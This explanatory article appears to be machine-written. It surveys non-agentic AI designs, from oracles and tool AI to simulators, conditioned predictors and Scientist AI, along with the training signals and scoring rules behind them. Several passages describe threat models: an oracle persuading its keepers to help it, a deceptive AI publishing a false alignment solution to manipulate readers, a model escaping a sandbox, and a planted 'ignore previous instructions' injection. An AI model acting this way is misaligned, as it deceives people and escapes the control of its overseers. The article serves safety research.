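# AI Systems That Model the World Without Acting, and How They Are Trained

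## Prediction, action and the sources of a training signal

Non-agentic AI is a family of proposals for AI systems that predict or explain the world and are designed to have little or no tendency to choose outputs for their effects. Suppose one AI system reads rainfall and gauge data each morning and returns the probability that the town downstream of a dam will flood within three days, while a second system reads the same data and sets the dam's gates. Both need a good model of the river, and the second may well contain a copy of the first, since choosing a gate setting requires predicting how each setting would change the water level. A forecast is judged by whether it matches what the river does, and a gate setting by whether it makes the river do what the operators want, so a gate controller that lets the town flood has failed even if its model predicted the flood accurately.

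The distinction between predicting and acting is not sharp. People act on forecasts, so a forecasting system affects the world. A few lines of code can also turn the forecaster into a dam operator by querying it about fifty gate settings and carrying out the safest one. Much of the work on non-agentic AI therefore treats agency as a matter of degree and examines which ingredients of it a given design supplies.

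### Agency as a matter of degree

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-agentic design called Scientist AI. Its influential account of agency, which builds on earlier work by David Krueger and Max Tegmark, has three ingredients that each come in degrees: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues from Bengio's organisation LawZero, gives examples ranging from a weighing scale, which can only display a weight, to a language model with internet access, which can send emails and run code. The flood forecaster has few affordances, like the scale, because it can only output a number, whereas the gate controller can move a great deal of water.

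Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one state of the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, because it favours winning over losing. According to Bengio and colleagues, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) does not, so long as its training simply fits its probabilities to the observations. If the developers artificially give one category double weight, the classifier does have a preference. For example, if the flood forecaster's developers count every flood in the training data twice, then under the usual scores a forecast that should be 0.7 comes out at about 0.82. This preference is minimal, since it concerns what the system reports and not what the river does, but it suggests that the bar for having some goal-directedness is low. Language models are a more important case. On this account, a model that has only learned the distribution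 of human text is not goal-directed, but further training on human approval can make it so, as can a scaffold, which is ordinary code around the model that decides what to ask it and what to do with its answers.

Intelligence, the remaining pillar, covers acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it. A non-agentic design keeps intelligence and restricts affordances and goal-directedness. According to the 2025 paper, the design "greatly reduces affordances and eliminates goal-directedness". Fornasiere and colleagues write more cautiously of limited affordances and a "marked lack" of goal-directedness, which fits better with the idea that all three pillars are matters of degree. Both papers hold that removing one pillar would already go far toward making a system non-agentic, and the 2025 paper defends restricting two as deliberate redundancy.

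An engineer can list a system's affordances by looking at what its outputs connect to. Goal-directedness is harder to inspect because it depends on what the model has learned, which depends on how training scores its outputs.

### Where the right answer comes from

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. In training, the network receives an input and produces an output, and a scoring procedure compares that output with a target that serves as the right answer. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score, and the cycle repeats many times. The score, or error, is the training signal. The target can come from several sources.

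One source of the training signal is a person's judgement. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, fit a second model (the reward model) to those preferences, and use its output as the score. Bengio and colleagues name two main forces in the training of current general-purpose systems: predicting how a truncated text continues, and searching for answers that human labellers will like. In the flood case, a panel of hydrologists could grade each forecast on how sound it looks, with the advantage that they could do it the same morning. Written grading criteria, or rubrics, are a variant of this method. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) explains why people who train forecasters want them: real outcomes arrive late, and a lucky guess can score well while a well-supported forecast turns out wrong. The drawback of using human judgement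 is that the score measures an answer's effect on the evaluator. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) object to human-feedback training for this reason in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

An automatic check can replace the panel. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that replaces the reward model with a fixed verification function. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), this removes the subjectivity and cost of collecting human preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where it works: proof checkers such as Lean for mathematics, unit tests for code, database lookup for factual questions, and wins and losses in games. A score of this kind is a *verifiable signal*. But a program can pass its tests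 without being correct, as the guide also notes, because a test suite covers only what its writers thought to test.

The developers need measurements of the river to check whether the town flooded, because neither a panel nor a proof checker can determine that. If they have thirty years of gauge readings, they can pick a past date, hide everything after it, ask the model for a forecast and compare the answer with the later readings. Text prediction works the same way, since the next word is already on the page. The developers can also ask about the coming week and wait. Either way, the score depends on what actually happened, which makes it a *world-revealed signal*.

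*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on its forecasts of real events once the outcomes are known. At 20:00 each day, the system gives the model a batch of questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. The model must search the web at least once before it answers with a probability, and the system stores the whole attempt. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, scores the stored forecasts and updates the model. Over five days of observation, it discarded about 36% of the questions because they had no retrievable answer by then.

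Papers often call both kinds of signal "verifiable", a loose usage that can mislead. *RLVR-World* (2025) trains models to predict the next state of an environment, scores their predictions against the recorded next state, and calls this a verifiable reward. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) does the same with news events that have since resolved. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) is more careful and puts forecasting in a "gray zone of verifiability", because the answer does not exist yet when the model makes its prediction.

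The labels "verifiable" and "world-revealed" describe different properties of a training signal. A signal is verifiable if a fixed procedure makes the comparison, without relying on anyone's opinion. It is world-revealed if the model's output is compared with something that happened in the world. A program that checks a flood forecast against a gauge record gives a signal that is both. A proof checker gives a signal that is only verifiable, because it needs no facts about the world. In *Future-as-Label*, a separate language model, frozen during training, reads later articles and decides whether each news event took place. That signal is world-revealed, but the comparison is closer to a judgment than to a fixed procedure.

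A win at chess is fully verifiable, yet the engine's own moves bring it about, and the chess engine is the standard example of a goal-directed system. So the fact that a training signal is verifiable doesn't show whether the system's output can change the answer that training then counts as right.

### Recorded and live outcomes

World-revealed signals divide on the same point, into recorded and live outcomes. A recorded outcome is already settled when the model makes its prediction. If the training question is whether a town flooded in a 2015 storm, an answer of 0.01 or 0.99 has no effect on what happened. A live outcome is observed after the prediction has been released, so the prediction can affect it. Suppose the forecaster announces a 0.9 chance of flooding on Thursday, and the dam's operators read this and lower the reservoir. The town stays dry. On Friday the training procedure gives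 the forecast a poor score, even though the forecast helped prevent the flood.

Turtel and colleagues train on recorded outcomes. They generated every question and answer before training began, and at each step they hide all articles published after the date of the question. The task resembles forecasting, but the model's outputs cannot affect the events. In *FutureWorld*, the outcomes are still open when the model answers, so a loop of the Thursday-to-Friday kind is possible, but only if the forecast reaches somebody who can act on it.

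Developers have ordinary engineering reasons for wanting live questions. With recorded ones, they have to make sure that the answer has not leaked into the model's earlier training or the documents it can search. Han and colleagues point out that the outcome of an event that has not happened yet cannot leak. They also want the model to practise finding evidence for itself, whereas earlier systems worked from a fixed set of articles.

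### Scoring a probability

When a forecaster answers a yes-or-no question with a probability, it is not obvious how to score the answer. The simplest rule, which gives the forecaster a score equal to the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred, rewards exaggeration, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows. A forecaster who believes that tomorrow is 70% likely to be sunny, 20% cloudy and 10% rainy has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 from reporting those probabilities, but 0.7 from claiming to be certain of sun.

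A *proper scoring rule* removes the incentive to misreport. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces these rules to meteorology, where Glenn Brier set out in 1950 to find a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". He chose the squared error. If the forecaster reports a probability r, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the loss is (r − y)², and lower is better.

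Suppose the forecaster believes the town has a 0.7 chance of flooding. Reporting 0.7 gives a loss of 0.09 if the town floods and 0.49 if it does not, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01 if the town floods and 0.81 if it does not, for an expected loss of 0.25.

| Reported chance | Brier loss if flood | Brier loss if no flood | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
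|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

The same result holds for any true belief p, because the expected Brier loss of reporting r is (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the penalty for reporting something other than p, and it is zero only when r equals p. The second term, 0.21 in this example, is the uncertainty in the event itself, which no report can reduce.

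The last column uses the other common rule, the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It is also lowest at 0.7. Unlike the Brier loss, which never exceeds 1, the log loss grows without limit as the forecaster nears certainty in the wrong direction. People who train models with it therefore limit the loss. Turtel and colleagues keep every forecast between 0.001 and 0.999, and Levy caps the penalty at 5. Choosing parameters to minimise the log score over a body of data is maximum likelihood, the most widely used method of fitting a probability model. The next-word training of language models is an instance of it.

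Waghmare and Ziegel write the general condition for a proper scoring rule as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q), where S(P, Q) is the expected loss from reporting the distribution P when the forecaster believes the outcome follows Q. The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P is Q. Q stays fixed as P varies, which means that the forecaster's report does not affect the probabilities of the outcome. This is true of any outcome already recorded, but may not be true of one that has yet to occur.

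### Reinforcement learning

Some training methods show the model the right answer and adjust the model to bring its output closer to that answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces an output, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that earned high rewards. It is never shown what it should have done. The reward may also come only after thousands of words of reasoning, with no indication of which words helped.

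Levy describes a popular method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model generates many attempts at the same problem, and a grader scores each one. The method then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With 32 attempts at a hard problem, one of them right (reward 1) and the rest wrong (reward 0), the right attempt gets a weight of roughly 5.5 and each wrong one about −0.18. Training then makes reasoning like that in the right attempt much more likely.

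In forecasting, the method's rewards depend partly on luck. Suppose the model gives four probabilities that a storm will flood a town, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the town floods. The forecast of 0.9 has the smallest Brier loss, so training pushes the model towards it, even if 0.7 was the best estimate the evidence allowed. Levy gives the example of a die. The right probability of rolling a six is 1/6, but when a six comes up, a forecast of 1 earns the highest reward. A proper scoring rule guarantees only that honest reports do best on average, so the model needs to train on many storms for the luck to average out.

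One way round this is to score the model against a probability instead of an outcome. Nobody knows the true probability of most events, so Levy substitutes the price on a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs. This gives a much smoother signal, but the target is now the traders' pooled judgement rather than what happened, so a model that matched the price perfectly would share the traders' mistakes.

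RL does not specify what the reward measures. The update rule is the same whether the reward is a panel's approval, a passed unit test, a Brier score for a forecast of a 2015 flood, or the state of the town after the gates have moved.

### Outer and inner alignment

Training can go wrong in two ways, whose usual names come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). *Outer alignment* concerns the gap between the training objective and what the designers wanted. In the example of the exaggerating weather forecaster, a model that met its objective perfectly would announce certainty every day, and the people who chose the scoring rule would be entirely at fault.

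*Inner alignment* concerns the gap between the training objective and what the trained model ends up pursuing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards, and the training signal does not distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate competently to either the door or the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, it has learned a different objective that fitted the training mazes equally well, even though nothing was wrong with the training objective.

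In the original definition, the second problem arises only if the trained network is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches internally for outputs that do well by some criterion. Hubinger and colleagues contrast this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in well but doesn't search for anything. Later writers often use the term more loosely, for any model that ends up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. Under either definition, behaviour during training may not show whether a model has the problem, since the door-seeker and the red-seeker behave alike until the doors change colour.

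### Prior and posterior

Some non-agentic designs, including Scientist AI, treat a calculated probability called the Bayesian posterior as the right answer. The calculation starts from a *prior*, a set of weights on the possible theories before any data come in. It multiplies each weight by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if that theory is true. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the *posterior*.

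Suppose there are two theories about the river. Under the first, it floods in one wet week out of ten. Under the second, which adds a mechanism upstream, it floods in half of them. Bengio and colleagues (2025) favour a prior that halves a theory's weight for each additional bit needed to state it. If the second theory takes two more bits to state, the priors are 0.8 and 0.2, and the chance of a flood in the next wet week is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

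Then a wet week comes and the town floods. The first theory's weight becomes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the second's 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, which rescale to about 0.44 and 0.56. The forecast for the following wet week rises to about 0.32, the average of the two theories' predictions under the new weights. A forecaster that adopted whichever theory was ahead would have forecast 0.1 before the flood and 0.5 after it. Bengio and colleagues like the method mainly because it averages over theories, since they worry about models that settle on one explanation when the data support several.

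The posterior can still give a poor forecast, even when it is calculated correctly, if the true theory is missing from the list or the prior gives it almost no weight. It is also impossible to compute exactly for anything much bigger than the two-theory river example, because the sum runs over every possible explanation, so in practice a neural network has to approximate it. But given a prior and a fixed set of data, each question has one correct posterior probability, which does not depend on what the network outputs or what people do after reading that output.

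## Oracles, tools and language models used as predictors

The early proposals for non-agentic AI had little to do with training. Researchers assumed a very capable system and asked how to limit what it does with its answers. Around 2020, language models provided a working example of a powerful predictor, and researchers began to ask what follows from training a system only to predict.

### Confining an oracle

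An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong. Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They worried that a superintelligent system could steer the future according to flawed motivations. Because a general solution to this problem had proved harder than expected, they considered a more limited system that "does not act in the world except by answering questions".

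The dam's operators would ask an oracle which gate setting will keep the town dry, and it would reply in text, with no connection to the gates. This design reduces the system's affordances but not its goal-directedness. It also doesn't restrict the training signal, so a system that learned to pursue some goal still counts as an oracle if it is placed behind a question-and-answer interface.

Most of the work is therefore in controlling the oracle. LessWrong lists measures such as physical security ("boxing"), rules about which questions are safe to ask, and utility indifference, which means designing the system's goals so that it gains nothing from whether or not a particular event happens. It also lists the danger of social engineering, in which the oracle persuades its keepers to help it. That danger is hard to remove because an oracle is useless unless somebody reads its answers and acts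 on them. "Thinking Inside the Box" concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

Later writers addressed how to score an oracle, which earlier work had left out. One proposal, the counterfactual oracle, is scored only when nobody reads its answer. Confinement did not become normal practice. Language models wait for a question and reply in text, but developers soon connected many of them to the web and let them run code.

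### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed *tool AI* in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critical review of a research group that worked on AI risk. He thought the discussion of oracles started from the wrong picture because everyone seemed to assume an agent locked in a box. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that would be served by tricking the user into taking it.

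Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as differing in their instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool displays A with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, as Karnofsky thought they could in nearly all software, they can replace "execute" with "display". The tool also works from a fixed data set. If more data would help, it reports what it would collect and why, and people decide whether to collect it. The proposal includes no training method, because Karnofsky was thinking of programs whose steps a programmer writes.

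Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute under review, replied the same year that most of the danger lies in the calculation step. Karnofsky had once sketched the planner as a short program that loops over all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and reports the one with the highest score. No real planner can check every action. Even Google Maps does not check every route, and on harder problems finding a good option takes most of the intelligence. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out what a given sequence of turns will do, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that outperforms humanity on such problems must be able to do original research and write its own code before it displays anything. A powerful tool would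 thus contain the same search over consequences as a powerful agent.

The display step has its own difficulties. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a pawn move only by a tree of billions of positions, which no person can check. If the developers respond by rewarding explanations that leave users with accurate beliefs, the program selects words for their effect on the user. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The tool's output is that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was bound to happen, and allowed that a planner of this kind might turn out to be the best design. His point was that somebody has to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a scoring rule.

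Karnofsky's argument for tool AI seems right about route planners, because a fixed procedure draws the map and nobody scores it by what the driver does next. The argument fails for language models trained on human approval, because their score depends on the reader's reaction. These models also lack the separable steps Karnofsky relied on, since a neural network returns text and programmers cannot locate a list of scored options inside it. The only part of tool AI that remains is the developer's choice of scaffold, which can either show the model's plan to a person and stop, or carry the plan out.

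The two also disagreed about which kind of software people would build. Karnofsky expected tools to be the default. Yudkowsky answered that most code, from memory allocation to the stability control in a car, acts without human approval because getting human advice usually takes too much time or effort, or adds too little. The growth of AI agents supports Yudkowsky's view here, though it does not settle which design is safer.

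### Microscope AI and STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) considers only systems built by machine learning and judges each proposal partly on its outer and inner alignment. Two of the proposals try to avoid building an agent or to avoid giving the system knowledge of people.

In *microscope AI*, developers train a predictor and then study it to learn about the data, rather than using its predictions. They fit a model to data they want to understand, such as thirty years of river records, and examine the network with transparency tools, which are methods for working out what its parameters compute. If the network has learned a link between snowmelt upstream and floods a week later, hydrologists can learn that link from it and set the floodgates themselves. Hubinger drew the idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compared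 studying a neural network to looking through a telescope, which teaches people something about the telescope but far more about the stars.

Hubinger judged that microscope AI is probably not outer aligned, at least in the limit of perfect prediction, although its source of right answers looks ideal. The data are on record before training starts, and nobody acts on the network's forecasts. His judgement rests on an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about the universal prior, an idealised prior that gives some weight to every possible program and more to shorter ones. Some short programs describe whole universes, and intelligent beings in such a universe might work out that someone is using their universe to make predictions, and skew those predictions for their own ends. A perfect predictor would have to give such programs real weight. Hubinger added that no computer can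 reach this limit and that practical approximations could be completely fine.

The safety of the proposal therefore depends on the transparency tools. Developers would use them during training to check that the network only models the data and performs no optimisation, and would halt training if they found any. It is an open question whether modelling and optimisation are distinct in this way. A good world model can answer "what is the best action for agent A to take in state x?", and doing so probably requires something like a search for the best action, so Yudkowsky's objection to tool AI also applies to the network's internal computation.

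Microscope AI also gives people knowledge and leaves all the work to them. That might suit a few large decisions, such as those of a chief executive, but not the control of a robot's hand or thousands of small choices an hour. Hubinger pointed to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as a sign that training strong predictors would be affordable, but left open the cost of extracting knowledge from them. Researchers have since worked hard to interpret the internals of networks, but mostly to check models that people also run.

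*STEM AI* is a proposal to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to use transparency tools to make sure that it represents nothing outside those problems. A model without a detailed representation of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people. The proposal does not specify the source of the training score, which could come from a proof checker or a laboratory measurement.

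Hubinger again thought the objective probably unsafe in the limit, because the best possible problem-solver might still acquire goals, such as gaining resources, that conflict with people's interests. Even a model that stays in its sandbox could build another model that leaves it. Hubinger saw two options: prevent all internal optimisation, as in microscope AI, or ensure that any optimisation is *myopic*, meaning that it judges each output by a fixed standard and ignores later consequences.

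The benefits could be large, since protein folding and finding cures are STEM problems. But a model that cannot reason about people cannot help align other AI systems with them. Hubinger feared that STEM AI might speed up technological progress, including progress toward more dangerous AI, without making that AI safer. Specialised scientific models, such as those for protein folding, come close to this approach within a single field. The general-purpose models that people now use for science and mathematics do not follow it at all, because they learned from human writing of every kind.

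### Language models as simulators

A model trained on all kinds of writing has to predict lies and novels as well as textbooks. *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, argues that the older categories do not fit such a model. It uses "GPT" to mean any transformer, the standard language-model architecture, trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one).

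The essay argues that GPT is a poor oracle because training rewards realism, not truth. If a prompt contains a question, the most likely continuation may be a wrong answer, a joke or another question. GPT also isn't a tool built for one task, and it is hard to describe as an agent with one set of goals, since it can produce a smuggler's plans and then a customs officer's. The essay calls it a *simulator*, and calls the characters and processes in its text *simulacra*. A simulator relates to its simulacra as the laws of physics relate to a student taking an exam. If the student fails, that isn't evidence of a defect in the laws. The essay's prediction orthogonality thesis holds that a model can likewise simulate an agent with any goal without having that goal itself.

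The argument that the objective is safe depends on how training works. From the sentence "The answer is a question", the model learns to predict "answer" after "The", "is" after "The answer", and so on. The model's guess never becomes part of the next prompt, and nobody observes what the guess leads to. As janus puts it, training puts pressure on the prediction itself and not on its consequences, so it gives the model no reason to make future text easier to predict or to resist being switched off.

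This argument is strong as a claim about what the training signal rewards but weaker as a claim about the trained model, and janus makes it conditional on inner alignment. It also doesn't cover the simulacra. A simulated schemer can write a harmful plan, and if a scaffold carries out the plan, it can do harm even if the simulator is indifferent to the outcome.

### Conditioning a predictor

If a language model can simulate anybody, the natural way to use it safely is to choose carefully whom it simulates. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) worked out this approach in detail in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They hoped that such a model could predict the results of long research projects, including research on making AI safe.

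They began from a problem with predictors that Christiano and colleagues had described in 2021. A model trained to predict what a security camera will show gives the same forecast whether a diamond stays in its vault or a thief takes it and puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the lens. Likewise, a model trained to predict a river gauge's readings would forecast a low reading whether the river is low or someone has lifted the gauge out of the water. A language model's "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world lead to text on the internet and developers then collect and filter that text. The right answer in training is whatever text comes out of this process, true or not.

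A prompt then serves as evidence. The model finds the states of the world that would best explain the text so far and predicts what the camera would show next. It infers the past as well as the future. For example, news that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that the treasure is there today. Hubinger and colleagues call such a prompt an *observation conditional*. A user can condition on a web page that reports a discovery, but not on the discovery being real.

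The paper argues that prediction is the easiest objective to inner-align because it is so simple, and it leaves most of outer alignment to the prompt. A small test with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's language model at the time, shows how much can depend on the prompt. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there is no single solution. When the same heading was labelled as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution, but the text it generated contained none.

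### Asking for a paper from 2036

Suppose a researcher in December 2026 wants to read alignment research from ten years later. The researcher prompts a model with the top of a web page showing the address of a well-known alignment forum, a date in December 2036, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and a note that leading experts have checked the argument. The model must continue with the most likely text, which depends on how such a page could come to exist.

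A model may treat a page dated 2036 as written by someone in the present who made up the date, because all its training text comes from the past. Hubinger and colleagues thought that the models of 2022 mostly behaved this way. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even in text with a future date. An earlier version often labelled newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, though it had labelled the same excerpts authentic with earlier dates. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence was weak. The model sometimes labelled an article inauthentic when it was dated 2050 but authentic when it was dated 2100, and it did not flag snow in New York in July. They suggested training on text in chronological order, so that the model always predicts later text from earlier text, or attaching a true date and web address to every document.

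If those measures work, the model treats the page as a real one from 2036 and has to infer who wrote it. The calculation is the same as for the two river theories, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose the model expects people to write 60% of the forum's posts in 2036 and AI systems to write 40%. It also expects one in 10,000 human posts and one in 500 AI posts to contain a solution that experts accept.

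| Author | Share of posts | Chance that a post fits the prompt | Product | Probability after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 7% |
| AI systems | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.0008 | 93% |

An ordinary post would probably have a human author, but asking for an exceptional post makes an AI author far more likely. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with chess. In 1990, the most likely source of an exceptionally strong game was a pair of exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer. They also found a possible sign of the effect in a version of GPT-3.5, which ended a short article on the future of AI with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." Further training as an assistant may have biased the model towards that line, so the example is weak evidence.

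If the model predicts that an AI wrote the paper, it also has to predict what kind of AI. A trustworthy author would be harmless, but a deceptive one might have published a false solution to manipulate its readers. This matters even if the predictor is not superintelligent, because a person of ordinary ability doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence would also be a poor source of advice. The method therefore seems to work only if the future was going to be safe anyway, which weakens the case for using it.

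Changing the date to 2026 does not remove the problem. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hidden, malign superintelligence already existing and being able to fake any web page. If the chance of people producing a full solution this month is 1 in 100,000, the hidden AI is about a hundred times more likely to be the explanation. Hubinger and colleagues conclude more generally that a prompt becomes dangerous once the probability of what it describes falls below the probability the model assigns to such an AI already existing.

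Their remedies try to stay above that floor. The researcher can add evidence that AI progress has stalled, such as a disaster that destroyed computer chip factories, though each addition makes the prompt less probable. Developers can filter AI-written text out of the training data, but a malign AI could get people to write what it wants. Splitting a large question into many modest ones helps if the pieces do not feed into each other. But if each run has an independent chance p of predicting a deceptive author, the researcher should expect one after about 1/p runs. They also advised asking for less, and never for more than the model can do, because a request beyond its ability raises the danger without improving the answer. They thought careful prompts might reach the level of the best conceivable human group but not safely go beyond it.

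A language model cannot change the text it is trained on, but people publish what models write, and developers collect it to train later models. Those models are then trained to predict text that earlier models wrote. Because more of their training data is AI-written, they should also assign a higher probability to a text having an AI author.

Developers get useful work out of models mainly by training a pretrained model further, often on human approval, until it behaves as a helpful assistant, rather than by conditioning. The simulator view has survived in a changed form as the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed in 2026. *R$^2$A* (2026), a paper on steering a model's persona, summarises it as the view that pretraining gives a model the capacity to simulate many personas, and that later training and the context shape which one appears. According to *Where is the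 Mind?* (2026), later training makes the assistant more likely to appear without erasing the other personas, so the assistant becomes a privileged character, whereas janus saw all characters as temporary. Janus's argument about the training signal does not apply to this later training, because the score does depend on text the model produced.

| Design | Output | Training signal | Outer-alignment claim |
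|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers to questions | Left open | None for the objective; safety rests on confinement |
| Tool AI | Scored options for people to choose from | Left open; the program scores options on a chosen parameter | No motive to mislead, since the program only displays its calculation |
| Microscope AI | Knowledge that people read from the network | Prediction error on recorded data | Probably not aligned in the limit; safety rests on transparency tools |
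| STEM AI | Solutions to technical problems | Performance on technical problems; exact score left open | Probably not aligned in the limit; ignorance of people makes deception harder |
| Simulator | Realistic continuations of any text | Log score on the next token of existing text | The signal does not reward consequences, but simulated characters may do harm |
| Conditioned predictor | The likeliest text given a chosen observation | The same log score | Depends on the prompt leading the model to predict trustworthy authors |

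## Scientist AI: a predictor trained on attributed statements

Before Scientist AI is trained, a program rewrites each claim in its training text as a record of who made it. The model then learns to estimate whether the claim is true, rather than which words come next. Hubinger and colleagues instead left the training text unchanged and looked for prompts that would make a language model predict what trustworthy authors would write.

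The most detailed account, a 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, describes a three-stage pipeline. Contextualization turns raw sources into attributed statements, a Predictor learns from those statements to assign probabilities to other statements, and a scaffold controls which probabilities are released. The paper mostly states conditions that each stage must meet and argues that a system meeting them would be accurate and safe, but it does not give step-by-step instructions for building one.

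### Rewriting the training text

Fornasiere and colleagues give two reasons for not training on raw text. First, people write for a purpose, such as persuading or entertaining, so a model that learns to continue their writing also learns how people pursue goals through language. Second, much of what people write is false. If someone flooded the internet with flat-Earth pages, an ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, and the more pages there were, the harder this would be to correct afterwards.

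Their remedy relies on the fact that even when a statement is false, it is true that someone made it at a certain time and place. For example, Ptolemy did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, although it does not. Contextualization therefore sorts everything in the training data into two kinds of record. A *factual observation* states a measured value, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proved statement, and is worded as fact. A *communication act* records that a named source said or wrote something, along with the venue and date.

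Bengio and colleagues take an example from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The contextualized record, that the FAQ stated this in 2025, is true. Whether the Earth accelerates upward is a *latent variable*, something nobody observed directly and the model has to infer from the rest of the data. They expect the model to give the claim a negligible probability, because it conflicts with most of the other evidence. Training on a thousand more pages that repeat the claim would mainly teach the model about the people who believe it.

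By default, the pipeline attributes each statement to its source. This lets it use text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false. The same goes for moral claims. Philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" has a truth value, but "this author said torture is wrong" clearly has one. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system trained this way is not guaranteed to arrive at the moral truth.

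The boundary between the two kinds of record is less clear than the definitions suggest. The paper lists "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact and lets the pipeline's designers assign a factual meaning to some scientific statements, yet it treats the scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts. LawZero's plain-language explanation, *The Case for Scientist AI*, gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although researchers inferred that link from many measurements rather than measuring it directly. If people decide which such conclusions enter the data as facts, their judgement becomes part of the training target. Mistakes here are also serious, because the model takes a factual record as certain but weighs an attributed claim against other evidence. The 2026 paper acknowledges that contextualization may introduce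 rare errors, and recommends data-quality checks and more cautious answers where safety is at stake.

The rewriting may also weaken some attacks. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the pipeline records that somebody wrote them, and the Predictor isn't trained to follow instructions. Someone who plants false claims in the training data likewise adds evidence only about what a source said. An attacker could still target the contextualization program and try to get a claim labeled as a measurement. Bengio and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

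### The Predictor

The Predictor, written Q, takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given that x is true. In LawZero's example, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. Q should give a popular myth a low probability of being true, even though a language model may rate the myth as a very likely continuation.

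The right answer for Q is the Bayesian posterior. The earlier river example had two theories, each giving a chance of flooding. Here the theories are causal models, which are programs that specify, for every statement, which other statements influence it and how, with some randomness added. The prior P₀ again favours short descriptions, but it rules no causal model out. Taking the dataset Dₙ of n records into account gives the posterior:

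Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Strictly, Dₙ includes the fact that somebody chose to record these statements and not others. For example, newspapers report floods but seldom report dry weeks, so a model that ignored this selection would overestimate how common floods are. Q is the neural network that approximates Pₙ.

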